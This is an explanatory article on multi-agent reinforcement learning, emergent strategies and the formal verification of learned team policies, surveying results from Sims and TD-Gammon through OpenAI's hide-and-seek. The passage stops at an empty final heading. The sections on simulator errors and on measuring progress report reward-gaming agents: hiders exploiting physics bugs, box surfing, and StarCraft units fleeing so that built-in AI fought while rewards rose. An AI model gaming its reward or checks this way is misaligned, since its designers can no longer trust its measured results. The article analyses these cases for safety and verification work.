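# Emergent strategies in multi-agent reinforcement learning and the verification of learned decentralized policies

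## How teams of agents are trained, and what it means to verify them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots, drones or video game players, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. They sometimes develop joint tactics that nobody programmed or expected, which researchers call emergent strategies. Their behavior is hard to guarantee because each agent acts on what a neural network computes from its own limited view, and the effect of its action depends on what its partners do at the same moment. Verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that such a system always meets a stated requirement.

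*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes single-agent reinforcement learning as a loop. The agent observes the state of its environment, meaning everything that affects what happens next, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that actions with good results become more likely. The policy is usually a neural network, and learning changes its weights. The algorithm tries to increase the return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards, rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The designer writes the reward function and the algorithm learns the behavior, so a carelessly written reward function can produce behavior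 the designer didn't intend.

### Two robots and one reward

The standard model for a team that shares a goal is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it by nine components. Two delivery robots on a warehouse grid are an example of such a team. Each robot picks up a parcel by driving onto it, delivers it by driving to the loading door, and sees only the cells next to its own.

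| Symbol | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| I | the set of agents | robot 1 and robot 2 |
| S | the set of states, with a probability for each starting state | every arrangement of robots and parcels on the grid |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i | north, south, east, west, wait |
| T(s, a, s′) | the probability that joint action a leads from state s to state s′ | one move in twenty fails because the wheels slip |
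| R(s, a) | the reward that the whole team receives | +1 for each delivery, −5 for a collision |
| Ωᵢ | the observations that agent i can receive | the contents of its own cell and the eight around it |
| O(a, s′, o) | the probability of joint observation o after joint action a has led to s′ | a camera misses a parcel one time in a hundred |
| H | the horizon, or number of steps | 200 |
| γ | the discount factor | 1, since the shift has an end |

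A joint action is one action from each robot, taken at the same time. Neither robot knows the state. Robot 1 has only its history h₁, the list of its own past actions and observations, and its local policy π₁ gives the probability of each action after that history. The joint policy is the pair of local policies, and the probability of a joint action is a product:

π(a₁, a₂ | h₁, h₂) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) · π₂(a₂ | h₂)

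Robot 1's factor does not include robot 2's history because execution is decentralized. Each agent acts only on its own observations and any messages it has received, without a central controller. A robot facing an empty aisle does better if it can remember whether it has just cleared that aisle, and Amato notes that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

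The number of possible joint policies grows very quickly. If the robots' sensors give only two readings, "clear" and "blocked", and the shift lasts four steps, each robot can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different observation histories. With five actions to choose from after each history, a robot has 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, deterministic policies, and the pair has 5³⁰, or roughly 9 × 10²⁰, joint policies. Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, which in practice means that the work grows about doubly exponentially, whereas a single agent that sees the full state can compute its best policy in polynomial time. Learning algorithms therefore look for good joint policies rather than the best one. Amato knows of no algorithm guaranteed to reach the best one under partial observation.

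When agents compete, each has its own reward function, and the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. The Dec-POMDP is the special case in which all agents share the same reward function.

### Training together, acting apart

A warehouse simulator has the positions of both robots, even though neither robot does. Most current methods exploit this through centralized training with decentralized execution, in which the learning algorithm may use any information about the whole team, but the finished policies may use only what each agent will have when deployed. One common design trains two networks per agent. A critic receives the full state and estimates the future return, and its estimates are used to correct the policy network, which receives only local observations. Engineers discard the critic after training. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider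 et al., 2019), the report on OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, used this design.

Another design learns a score Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for each agent's actions and trains the scores so that their sum approximates the value of the joint action. A sum is largest when every term is largest, so each agent can later pick its own highest-scoring action without communicating with the others. In many team tasks, however, the joint value does not split into a sum. Amato also cautions that nobody has formally defined the broader approach, and that critics with access to central information often do about as well as purely local ones and sometimes worse, though many assume they are better.

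Agents on a team often share parameters, meaning they all use the same set of network weights. They still behave differently because they observe different things, and designers can encourage them to specialize by giving the network each agent's index number as an input. Sharing mostly reduces the amount of data needed for training. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own weights, the same strategies appeared, but took more training.

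Self-play supplies the partners and opponents for training. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself, though many papers use the term more loosely for any agents that run the same learning algorithm. Its practical advantage is that the opponent is always about the right strength. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical scheme, in which one side's policy stays frozen while the other side adapts to it, and then they swap. An agent may become very good against its current opponent but forget how to beat earlier ones. A common remedy is to keep a pool of old opponents and draw from it, choosing the harder ones more often.

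All of this happens while every agent is changing, and the change makes learning harder than it is for one agent alone. Suppose for simplicity that both robots see the full state. The world as robot 1 experiences it follows

T₁(s, a₁, s′) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s, a₁, a₂, s′), summed over robot 2's actions a₂.

Each update to robot 2 changes the environment robot 1 is learning, because π₂ is inside the sum, even though the floor and the wheels, which determine T, stay the same. Researchers call this nonstationarity, or the moving target problem. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates it with repeated rock-paper-scissors. When one player starts to favor paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first adapts in turn, and the players can keep adapting to each other indefinitely.

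A shared reward can also reinforce an agent's mistakes. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of two agents gathering resources on a grid. One agent turns away from a resource it has seen just as its partner picks up another. The team receives a positive reward, so the learning algorithm reinforces the first agent's turning away.

### What counts as an emergent strategy

"Emergent" is often used loosely. Here, a learned team's strategy is emergent if no term of the reward function directly rewarded it and the system's designers did not expect it.

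In the warehouse, keeping apart fails the reward test because the designer penalized collisions. Suppose instead that the robots form a relay, in which one brings parcels to a narrow doorway and the other carries them on. The relay passes because the reward counts deliveries and has no term for doorways or handovers. Anyone with the code can check this. The foresight test is harder to apply from outside because it requires some record of what the designers had in mind. Baker and colleagues left such a record. They reported that they gave no explicit incentive to touch objects, and that at one point they thought they had seen the last strategy but were then surprised by two more.

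Surprise also fades with familiarity. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère made surprise part of a test for emergence. A designer describes a system in terms of local interactions, and an observer who knows that design describes the system's overall behavior in different terms. The behavior is emergent if the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer. In their view, simulated flocks clearly passed in 1987, when artificial birds with three local steering rules parted around an obstacle and joined up again. By 1999, computer graphics used the technique so widely that one could argue it no longer passed. They thought a robot that follows walls because it both seeks walls and avoids obstacles never passed, since anyone who knows the two rules can work out the result.

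So whether a strategy is emergent depends partly on who is observing and when, and cannot be determined from the network's weights. Some writers define emergence without reference to an observer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts as emergent anything a group exhibits that none of its parts exhibits alone, and explicitly excludes tool use by individual agents, such as that seen in hide-and-seek. That definition suits questions about collective goals. The foresight test has an advantage for questions of safety because it identifies strategies that nobody foresaw, and therefore nobody has written a check for.

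### Proof and test

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, imagined an engineer who evolves a garbage-collecting robot and measures that it picks up 72% of the litter, but cannot explain how it does so. They argued that engineers can trust classical designs because these rest on theories with known limits, but that emergent designs have no such theory behind them, so only extremely rigorous testing could justify confidence in them.

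Learned policies can fail in rare situations that even rigorous testing may miss. Suppose a trained pair of robots collides from one in 10,000 starting arrangements. A tester who tries 1,000 arrangements at random will see no collision about nine times in ten. More tests raise the chance of finding a collision, but passing them doesn't prove that the robots never collide.

Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds in all cases instead of testing a sample of them. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists its inputs as a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property. The verifier returns "yes" if every behavior that the models allow satisfies the property. Otherwise it returns "no", typically with a counterexample, which is a run that violates the property and that engineers can replay. A behavior here means a whole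 run. This matters because, as *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out, a policy can be robust at each single step and still reach a dangerous state as small errors accumulate.

Properties come in two main kinds. A safety property states that something bad never happens. For example, the two robots never occupy the same cell in any later state sₜ, whichever permitted state they start from. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for instance that every parcel reaches the door. A team needs both, because two robots that never move satisfy the safety property without delivering anything. A single recorded collision disproves safety, but no finite recording disproves liveness, since the parcel might still arrive later. Engineers often avoid this problem by adding a deadline. "Every parcel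 arrives within 200 steps" is a safety property, so a recording of one late parcel disproves it.

A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe system safe. It is complete if it always reaches a yes or a no and, as *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) requires, reports only real violations. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound and one that answers "safe" to everything is complete. Many practical verifiers keep soundness and give up completeness. They replace the reachable set, all the states that the system can get to, with an over-approximation, a larger and simpler set that is sure to contain it. If the larger set contains no collisions, neither does the reachable set. If it does contain one, the alarm may be false. For example, a verifier might draw a rectangle around a robot's L-shaped route and report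 a collision with another robot parked in the corner that the route never enters.

Even a sound proof that a policy has some property can fail in practice if its model of the world is wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) observes that the model need not be complete, as long as it covers every effect that bears on the property, with a margin if possible. A proof that assumes a robot's wheels slip once in twenty moves doesn't cover a wet floor, where they may slip more often. The arithmetic in the proof can also differ from the computer's. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) notes that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single-precision arithmetic and to 1 in double precision. It presents networks that behave well in the exact arithmetic of the proof but badly on a particular machine. Tests have an advantage here because they can run on the machine itself.

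The guarantee also depends on the property being proved. A proof that the robots never share a cell does not rule out two robots colliding head-on as they swap cells, unless the property also forbids swaps. People are more likely to overlook such cases when agents learn strategies that nobody foresaw.

The last assumption is that the policies stay fixed. Seshia and colleagues warn that a system that keeps learning after the proof needs a new proof, or one that already allows for the changes. In a team, this applies to the partners as well. Robot 2 is part of robot 1's environment, and Amato shows that once robot 2's policy is fixed, robot 1 faces an ordinary single-agent problem. A verifier can also fix robot 2's policy, but the result then holds only for that policy. If both robots learned to keep right in a corridor, the proof no longer applies when robot 2 is replaced by a robot that learned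 to keep left. If the verifier instead allows robot 2 to do anything, it can usually prove nothing, because robot 2 could drive into robot 1 even when robot 1 is standing still.

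## Unplanned strategies in self-play before hide-and-seek, 1994 to 2019

For 25 years before OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, simulated opponents were finding tactics that nobody had planned. The historical results in this section show what the methods and computers of their time could produce, not the limits of what agents can learn today.

### Evolved creatures and a backgammon program

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims had pairs of virtual creatures compete for a cube. Each creature was a set of jointed blocks with a small control network, and both the body and the network evolved. No creature learned anything during its life. Instead, the program kept the best-scoring fifth of the population and filled the remaining places with their altered offspring. After eight simulated seconds, a creature at distance d₁ from the cube, whose opponent was at distance d₂, scored

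f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

with some extra credit for wrapping itself around the cube. A creature that finished 1 unit away with its opponent at 3 units scored 1.5. If it also shoved the opponent out to 9 units, it scored 1.8. So creatures that pinned their rivals down were doing something that Sims had rewarded, at least in general terms. But no term described batting the cube aside with one arm and catching it with the other, which several creatures evolved and the overall winner did fastest.

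Sims had foreseen some tricks. He made tall creatures start farther back so that they couldn't win by toppling onto the cube. He missed others, and in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* he mentions outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating".

Backgammon is a better test of surprise because experts already had firm opinions about good play. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that estimated how a game would end from any position and used those estimates to choose moves for both sides. The only reward came at the end and depended on who won and whether the win counted double. During play, the learning rule moved each estimate toward the next one, so the effect of the result gradually spread back to earlier positions. The first networks received only the positions of the checkers. After 200,000 games, the best of them matched Tesauro's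 previous program, which had learned from expert games. The versions that played champions also had hand-made features, so their skill did not come from self-play alone.

The best-documented surprise before hide-and-seek came from the backgammon program TD-Gammon. For 30 years, experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, accepting a high risk of losing ground for the chance of a strong position. TD-Gammon rated splitting its two rearmost checkers more highly. In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published the program's analysis. A few top players then tried the split successfully in tournaments, and by 1995 the old move had virtually disappeared from tournament play. The players' results are more independent evidence for the split than the analysis, in which TD-Gammon played out both options against itself.

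### Wrestlers, apple gatherers and footballers

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, applied self-play to simulated humanoid and four-legged bodies in one-on-one contests. In sumo, the winner received +1000 and the loser −1000, and a draw cost both −1000. A body that cannot stand almost never wins by chance, so the researchers added a temporary reward sₜ for basic skills such as staying upright:

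rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)R

The weight α on the other rewards fell from 1 to 0 over roughly the first 10–15% of training, after which only the contest result R, given at the last step, counted. Wrestlers learned a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In one run, a wrestler learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. In other games, a runner ducked past a blocker's raised arm, and a penalty kicker moved quickly left and right to fool the goalkeeper. None of these tactics was specified in the reward. The goalkeeper's saves are a weaker example, since the researchers gave it a bonus of 500 for touching the ball to make its defending look more realistic. All these tactics are familiar from human sport, but they were hard to predict because they often differed between training runs.

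*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes *Gathering*, a game in which two agents earned +1 for each apple they collected. They could also fire a beam, which earned no reward but removed the rival for a while after two hits. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples grew back slowly and where hits removed the rival for longer. This aggression passes the reward test for emergence but hardly passes the foresight test, because the researchers had set out to see whether scarcity would cause conflict.

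They then played peaceful policies, learned where apples were plentiful, against aggressive ones, learned where apples were scarce. Let R be the average return when both agents are peaceful and P when both are aggressive. When the two types meet, the aggressive agent gets T and the peaceful one S. The game is a social dilemma if

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

Most versions of Gathering that met these conditions were prisoner's dilemmas, in which T > R and P > S. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each has some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does.

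Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in a hunting game that gave two wolves a larger reward when they were close together at the kill. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. In both games, the larger networks learned the harder behavior. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still uses Gathering to test policies written by language models.

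In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), Liu, Lever and colleagues trained agents to play two-against-two football. They rewarded agents for scoring, moving toward the ball and sending it toward the opposing goal, and penalized them for conceding, but did not reward passing. At first every player chased the ball. Later, teammates spread out, and passes of more than 10 meters became as common as interceptions over that distance. The overall balance of passes and interceptions stayed flat, so the match statistics are evidence of better passing only at long range.

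A staged test gives better evidence. The researchers gave one player the ball, placed two opponents ahead of it and put a teammate on its left or right. After 5 billion training steps, the player always dribbled. After 80 billion, it looked for a pass, and its choice depended on where the teammate stood. The passing was unrewarded, but it was not very surprising because the researchers were hoping for cooperation.

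### Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes the most elaborate of these experiments, which was run at DeepMind. Two teams of two played five-minute games on a modified version of the video game *Quake III Arena*. A player scored by carrying the opponents' flag from their base to its own while its own team's flag was there. A player tagged by an opponent dropped any flag it was carrying and was sent back to its base. The walls and bases changed position between games. Each agent saw only its own 84-by-84-pixel view, learned separately, and had no channel for sending messages to its teammate.

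Each player takes 4,500 actions in a game, and a single win or loss at the end gives little information about which of them helped. Agents that received only this reward learned nothing. The researchers therefore trained a population of 30 agents on two levels. On the lower level, agent p learned by reinforcement learning to increase

J_inner = E[Σ γᵗ wₚ(ρₜ)]

Here ρₜ is the game event at step t, and wₚ is the agent's own table of 13 rewards for events such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or a teammate scoring. On the upper level, the training program changed these tables to increase

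J_outer = P(agent p's team wins)

It did this with population-based training, which combines learning with evolution. For example, agent A might get a large reward for picking up flags and agent B for tagging opponents. If teams of B usually beat teams of A, the program overwrites A with a copy of B's network, reward table and learning settings. It then changes a few of the copied numbers by 20%, and the new agent continues learning. Each agent played about 450,000 games, mostly with and against others of similar skill.

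The designers still chose the sign of each starting reward, such as plus for picking up a flag and minus for being tagged. Evolution could change only the sizes, because a change of 20% cannot reverse a sign. During training, the reward for picking up the flag shrank, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for an opposing capture doubled.

To find tactics without specifying them in advance, the researchers cut games into two-second pieces and had an algorithm sort them into 32 groups. In one group, agents waited in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. In another, they followed a teammate who carried the flag, a behavior that became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base was most common late in training, when the penalty for opposing captures had grown. None of the 13 events was waiting, following or standing guard. Human players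 already knew the base-camping tactic, so the main surprise was that agents found it from pixels and points.

Forty people with experience of first-person games played in tournaments with and against the agents. Pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of people. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate. Part of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions and better aim. They took 258 milliseconds on average to fire at a newly visible opponent, compared with 559 for people, and hit with 80% of their shots, compared with 48%. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still beat the game's scripted players more often than people did, but their margin in flags was similar to that of people.

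After six hours of practice on one fixed map, two professional game testers could beat the agents consistently. They studied the routes the agents used most and drew up plans to avoid them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games. The agents' skill carried over to new maps, but determined opponents could exploit their habits. Later researchers examined this weakness systematically.

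The researchers also examined what information the networks held. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five moments from the recent past to the near future, which made 200 features. For each feature they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the network's internal activations h:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·h + b))

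The probe learns only the weights v and the constant b. If it predicted a feature well on games left out of its training, the researchers counted the agent as knowing that feature. The probe scored 91% at predicting whether both flags had been dropped and were lying away from their bases, where guessing would score 50%. The same probe scored 70% on an agent trained by plain self-play with the game's standard points.

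Some features could be read from a single neuron, such as one that was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. After 45,000 games this information was spread over many neurons, and by about 200,000 games a single neuron encoded it.

A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the agent may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change something and see whether the agent's actions change. Liu and colleagues gave one of their simulated football players false positions for its teammate. This affected the player's choices more as training went on, and more than changing either opponent's position alone. Later tools for identifying roles in a team build on both probes and interventions like this one.

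### Why competition produces more than a fixed task

Baker and colleagues point out that an agent with a fixed task has little left to learn once it has solved that task. An agent learning to wrestle, by contrast, has to stay upright against an opponent that is getting better at pushing. Here the moving target problem helps the designer, because each agent faces a new task as the other improves. Researchers call such a sequence of tasks an autocurriculum. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) relies on the same effect within a population of players.

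In one test, Bansal and colleagues left the reward for basic movement on throughout training. Their sumo wrestlers learned only to stand and move to the center of the ring, and they lost clearly to wrestlers trained mostly on the contest result. Sumo skills also helped outside the contest. In the weakest simulated wind, a sumo wrestler stayed upright for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent that had learned to walk alone.

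Competition does not always work this well. In one of Sims's runs, one species found a good strategy early and the other never caught up. Agents also need varied opponents. Humanoid wrestlers trained only against the latest version of their opponent won 25% of matches against wrestlers from other training schemes, whereas those trained against versions from the more recent half of training won 63%. Tesauro thought backgammon's dice helped by forcing the program into varied positions. In a game without chance, a program might settle on a terrible strategy that works only against itself. Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, later produced a competitive backgammon program without Tesauro's learning rule, by making simple trial-and-error changes to a champion network. Their result suggests that much of Tesauro's success came from the game and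 the improving opponent.

The environment must also contain strategies for agents to discover. In Gathering, differences in how often agents fired appeared early and mostly persisted, probably because agents could do little besides collect apples and shoot.

By 2019, researchers had applied self-play to much richer games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, Farhi and colleagues, 2019) presents OpenAI Five, which played the five-against-five video game *Dota 2* and faced the professional team OG. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Baker and colleagues credited both systems with superhuman play but considered the behavior in such games abstract and remote from the physical world. They chose hide-and-seek, a simpler game, and filled it with objects that the agents could move.

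## What the hide-and-seek agents learned in 2019

OpenAI's game runs in MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of solid objects. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers on a square floor with boxes, ramps and fixed walls. The layout changes from game to game. An agent moves by applying a force to its own body. It can also grab an object in front of it or lock the object in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to run away or move objects around.

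After this preparation phase, every agent receives its team's reward at each step:

r(hiders) = +1 if no seeker can see any hider, and −1 otherwise

r(seekers) = −r(hiders)

If the hiders stay out of sight for 100 of the remaining 144 steps, each hider scores 100 − 44 = 56 and each seeker scores −56. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area. Each agent acts on its own memory and its own observations, which give the positions of visible objects as numbers instead of pixels. It receives no information about agents or objects that are behind it or hidden by a wall.

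### Six stages of play

| Stage | Games played so far | New behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing | from the start | Seekers chase hiders, who run away |
| Fort building | 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and stay inside |
| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers push a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump in |
| Ramp defense | 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
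| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort |
| Surfing defense | 458 million | Hiders lock every box before they build |

The counts up to box surfing come from Baker and colleagues. The last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts the start of surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million games.

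Each strategy changed what was worth learning next. A ramp is of little use to a seeker while the hiders are running around in the open, but it becomes useful once they sit behind boxes that the seeker cannot unlock. The hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area, but a seeker can still climb a locked ramp. Boxes are too high to climb from the floor, so the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp and use the ramp to climb onto the box.

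Riding the box depended on a quirk of the simulator. The movement action adds a force F to the agent's body whether or not the agent is standing on the floor, and grabbing a box ties the box to the agent. Take an agent of mass m on a box of mass M, with friction f between the box and the floor. In a simple model, as long as F is greater than f, agent and box speed up together at

a = (F − f) / (m + M)

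A person standing on a real box cannot move it by holding on and trying to walk. Their feet push the box backward while their grip pulls it forward, and the two forces cancel. The simulator applies the force directly to the agent, with no opposite force on the box to cancel it.

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defense to be the last stage. Surfing appeared after another 270 million games, more than twice as many as the first four stages took combined.

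The hiders also had to work as a team, because they all lose the point if a seeker spots one of them. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues describe this as a division of labor, but the increase is only modest evidence for that, since three hiders who ignored one another would probably also lock more boxes than one. It does show that the extra hiders didn't merely wait for a teammate to finish the fort.

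### What the progression depended on

The later stages appeared only under favorable conditions. One was a large enough batch, which is the amount of experience the learning algorithm averages over before each change to the network. With the standard batch of 64,000 samples, each ten steps long, the agents needed about 132 million games and 34 hours of training to reach ramp defense. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, they did not reach it within the allotted number of games, according to OpenAI's post. From 32,000 upward, larger batches shortened training but hardly changed the number of games needed.

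Fewer stages appeared when Baker and colleagues reduced the randomness in the team sizes, objects and layouts, and in some of the simplest versions the hiders ran away, carrying boxes as shields. When each critic received only what its own agent could see, play got no further than ramp use. Giving the critics central information therefore helped here, although Amato's survey found that it often doesn't.

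The strategies also depended on competition. OpenAI trained other agents without opponents and rewarded them for reaching situations they had seldom been in before. These agents moved boxes around with no apparent purpose, and they did less with the objects as the definition of a "situation" became more detailed.

A training run is therefore a risky basis for inferring what agents in a given world could learn. A laboratory using an eighth of OpenAI's batch size would have seen at most three stages, and might reasonably have concluded that there were no more.

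### Errors in the simulator

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behavior, describes an early version of the game in which the floor had no edge. Hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and then ran backward forever, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers. To stop this, the researchers added walls around the play area and the penalty for leaving it.

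The agents kept finding exploits after the area was fenced in. Quanta Magazine described the simulator as preventing impossibilities such as agents walking through walls. But hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the game, so the seekers could no longer use it. Seekers found another error that, as Packt Hub reported, let them launch themselves upward off a ramp.

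Box surfing can be seen as either a strategy or an exploit. Quanta Magazine presented it as a more innovative use of tools than the programmers had imagined. Baker and colleagues counted it as a stage of strategy, but in their closing discussion they also listed it, along with endless running, as an exploit of small inaccuracies in the environment. They removed endless running and kept box surfing. Both behaviors won games in ways the designers had not intended, and the network could not distinguish a tactic from a bug because both earned the same reward.

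Dharna and colleagues argue that this should be expected in general. Designers leave many constraints unstated because a human player would respect them anyway, while a learning agent is bound only by the constraints that somebody has programmed. Jakob Foerster, who worked on a set of training battles in *StarCraft II*, told Dharna and colleagues about another example from team games. Rewards were rising in the first experiments, and the team thought its agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the zone where the learned policies controlled them. Outside it, the game's built-in AI took over the units and fought competently. The researchers fixed this by changing the rules at the boundary.

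### How the researchers told the stages apart

A rising reward misled Foerster's team. Reward is even less informative in hide-and-seek, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because it mainly shows which side is ahead. The curve looks the same whether both sides have stopped learning or both are improving at the same pace. Chess-style ratings can show that an agent beats its older versions but, as OpenAI points out, not whether it has found a new tactic or become better at an old one.

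So the researchers instead measured how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked, with separate figures for the preparation phase and the rest of the game. Fort building shows up as boxes locked during preparation, and ramp use as ramps that move afterward. But a total distance doesn't show where a ramp went, and somebody has to decide what to measure. A count of locked ramps is most useful to someone who already suspects that locking ramps matters. OpenAI expected good measures like these to become difficult and costly to design as environments grew.

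The researchers therefore proposed measuring progress instead by testing whether the agents' skills helped them learn something else. They trained three kinds of networks on each of five new tasks: those from hide-and-seek, those trained to seek out rare situations, and those starting from random weights.

| Test | Task | How the hide-and-seek networks did |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch objects disappear to the left or right and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than the networks trained on rare situations |
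| Lock and return | Find a box among several rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both others |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order that the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both others |
| Blueprint construction | Put boxes on marked spots | Slightly better than both others |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as networks starting from random weights, but slower to reach it |

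Agents that had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games learned to build one around a cylinder more slowly than networks that had never built anything. Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents could reuse what they had learned about recognizing objects and their positions, which was enough for some of the tasks. They thought the building skill was too entangled with the rest of the hide-and-seek policy to be separated by brief retraining.

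This is evidence that the agents lacked a general understanding of shelters or tools. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist interviewed by Quanta Magazine, asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them animals' ability to solve new problems. Based on the five tests, the hide-and-seek agents were much closer to being fitted to one niche. For verification, this means a list of what a team does in training is a poor guide to what the same networks will do, or quickly learn to do, in another setting.

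### Later versions of the game

In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the first four stages in a smaller version of the game with two hiders, one seeker, one box, one ramp and a single room. Their method needed half as many samples as ordinary self-play. Yi Wu, one of the original researchers, took part, so the replication is not fully independent.

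The method also helps explain why the original agents took so long. Suppose the first player in rock-paper-scissors scores only by winning n rounds in a row, and the game ends the first time this player fails to win. With random play, the chance of scoring is 1 in 3ⁿ, or 1 in 59,049 for ten rounds, so the learning algorithm almost never receives the reward. If training instead starts at the last round and works backward, the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to n. Building a fort is similar, because moving one box brings no reward until the last gap is closed.

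In hide-and-seek nobody can say in advance which positions correspond to the last round. Chen and colleagues therefore stored positions from earlier games and started most new games from one of them, choosing position s more often if it had a high weight

w(s) = α · (E[V_new(s) − V_old(s)])² + Var[V(s)]

V(s) is the predicted result from position s, expressed from one side's point of view. Each side has its own network for predicting it, and E and Var denote the mean and variance over the two predictions. A position gets a high weight if the predictions have recently changed or if the two networks disagree, both of which suggest there is still something to learn there. The constant α balances the two terms. While the hiders were learning to build forts, the method mostly started them inside the room, where they only had to block the door with the box.

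*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, by Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), is weaker evidence than its title suggests. Its agents could fly, so the researchers left out ramps. They also rewarded hiders for closing a door or window, which means they had asked for forts. The study reports that hiders learned to build shelters in 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million for OpenAI, but OpenAI's figure counts whole games of 240 steps, which comes to 6 billion steps. A comparison within the study is more useful. After 3.3 million steps, hiders that began in the hardest layout had learned only to run away, while those that worked up through easier layouts learned to barricade themselves.

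Computing time is now much less of an obstacle to repeating the experiment. *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the environment that runs at more than 1.9 million steps per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, simulating the 380 million games that led up to box surfing would take a little over 13 hours, not counting the time to train the networks.

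The newest version replaces most of the trial and error with knowledge the agents already have. In *AgentGarten* (2026), one hider and one seeker, both run by a pretrained AI model, see the scene as video and act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each side reviews its own failures and adds notes to a playbook for the next round. Hiders were building shelters by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers were using a ramp to get over walls by round 10 (at most 50 games). In 2019, these strategies took 25 million and 100 million games.

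*AgentGarten* cautions that this is not a direct comparison of efficiency, because the model had learned about objects, tools and geometry from the web before its first game. The OpenAI experiment was also widely publicized, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of forts and ramps in hide-and-seek. *AgentGarten* does not report surfing, and neither do the other two studies, one of which used a game with only four stages and the other agents that could fly. The evidence for surfing, the most surprising of the 2019 results, therefore still comes only from OpenAI's own training runs.

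### How foreseeable the strategies were

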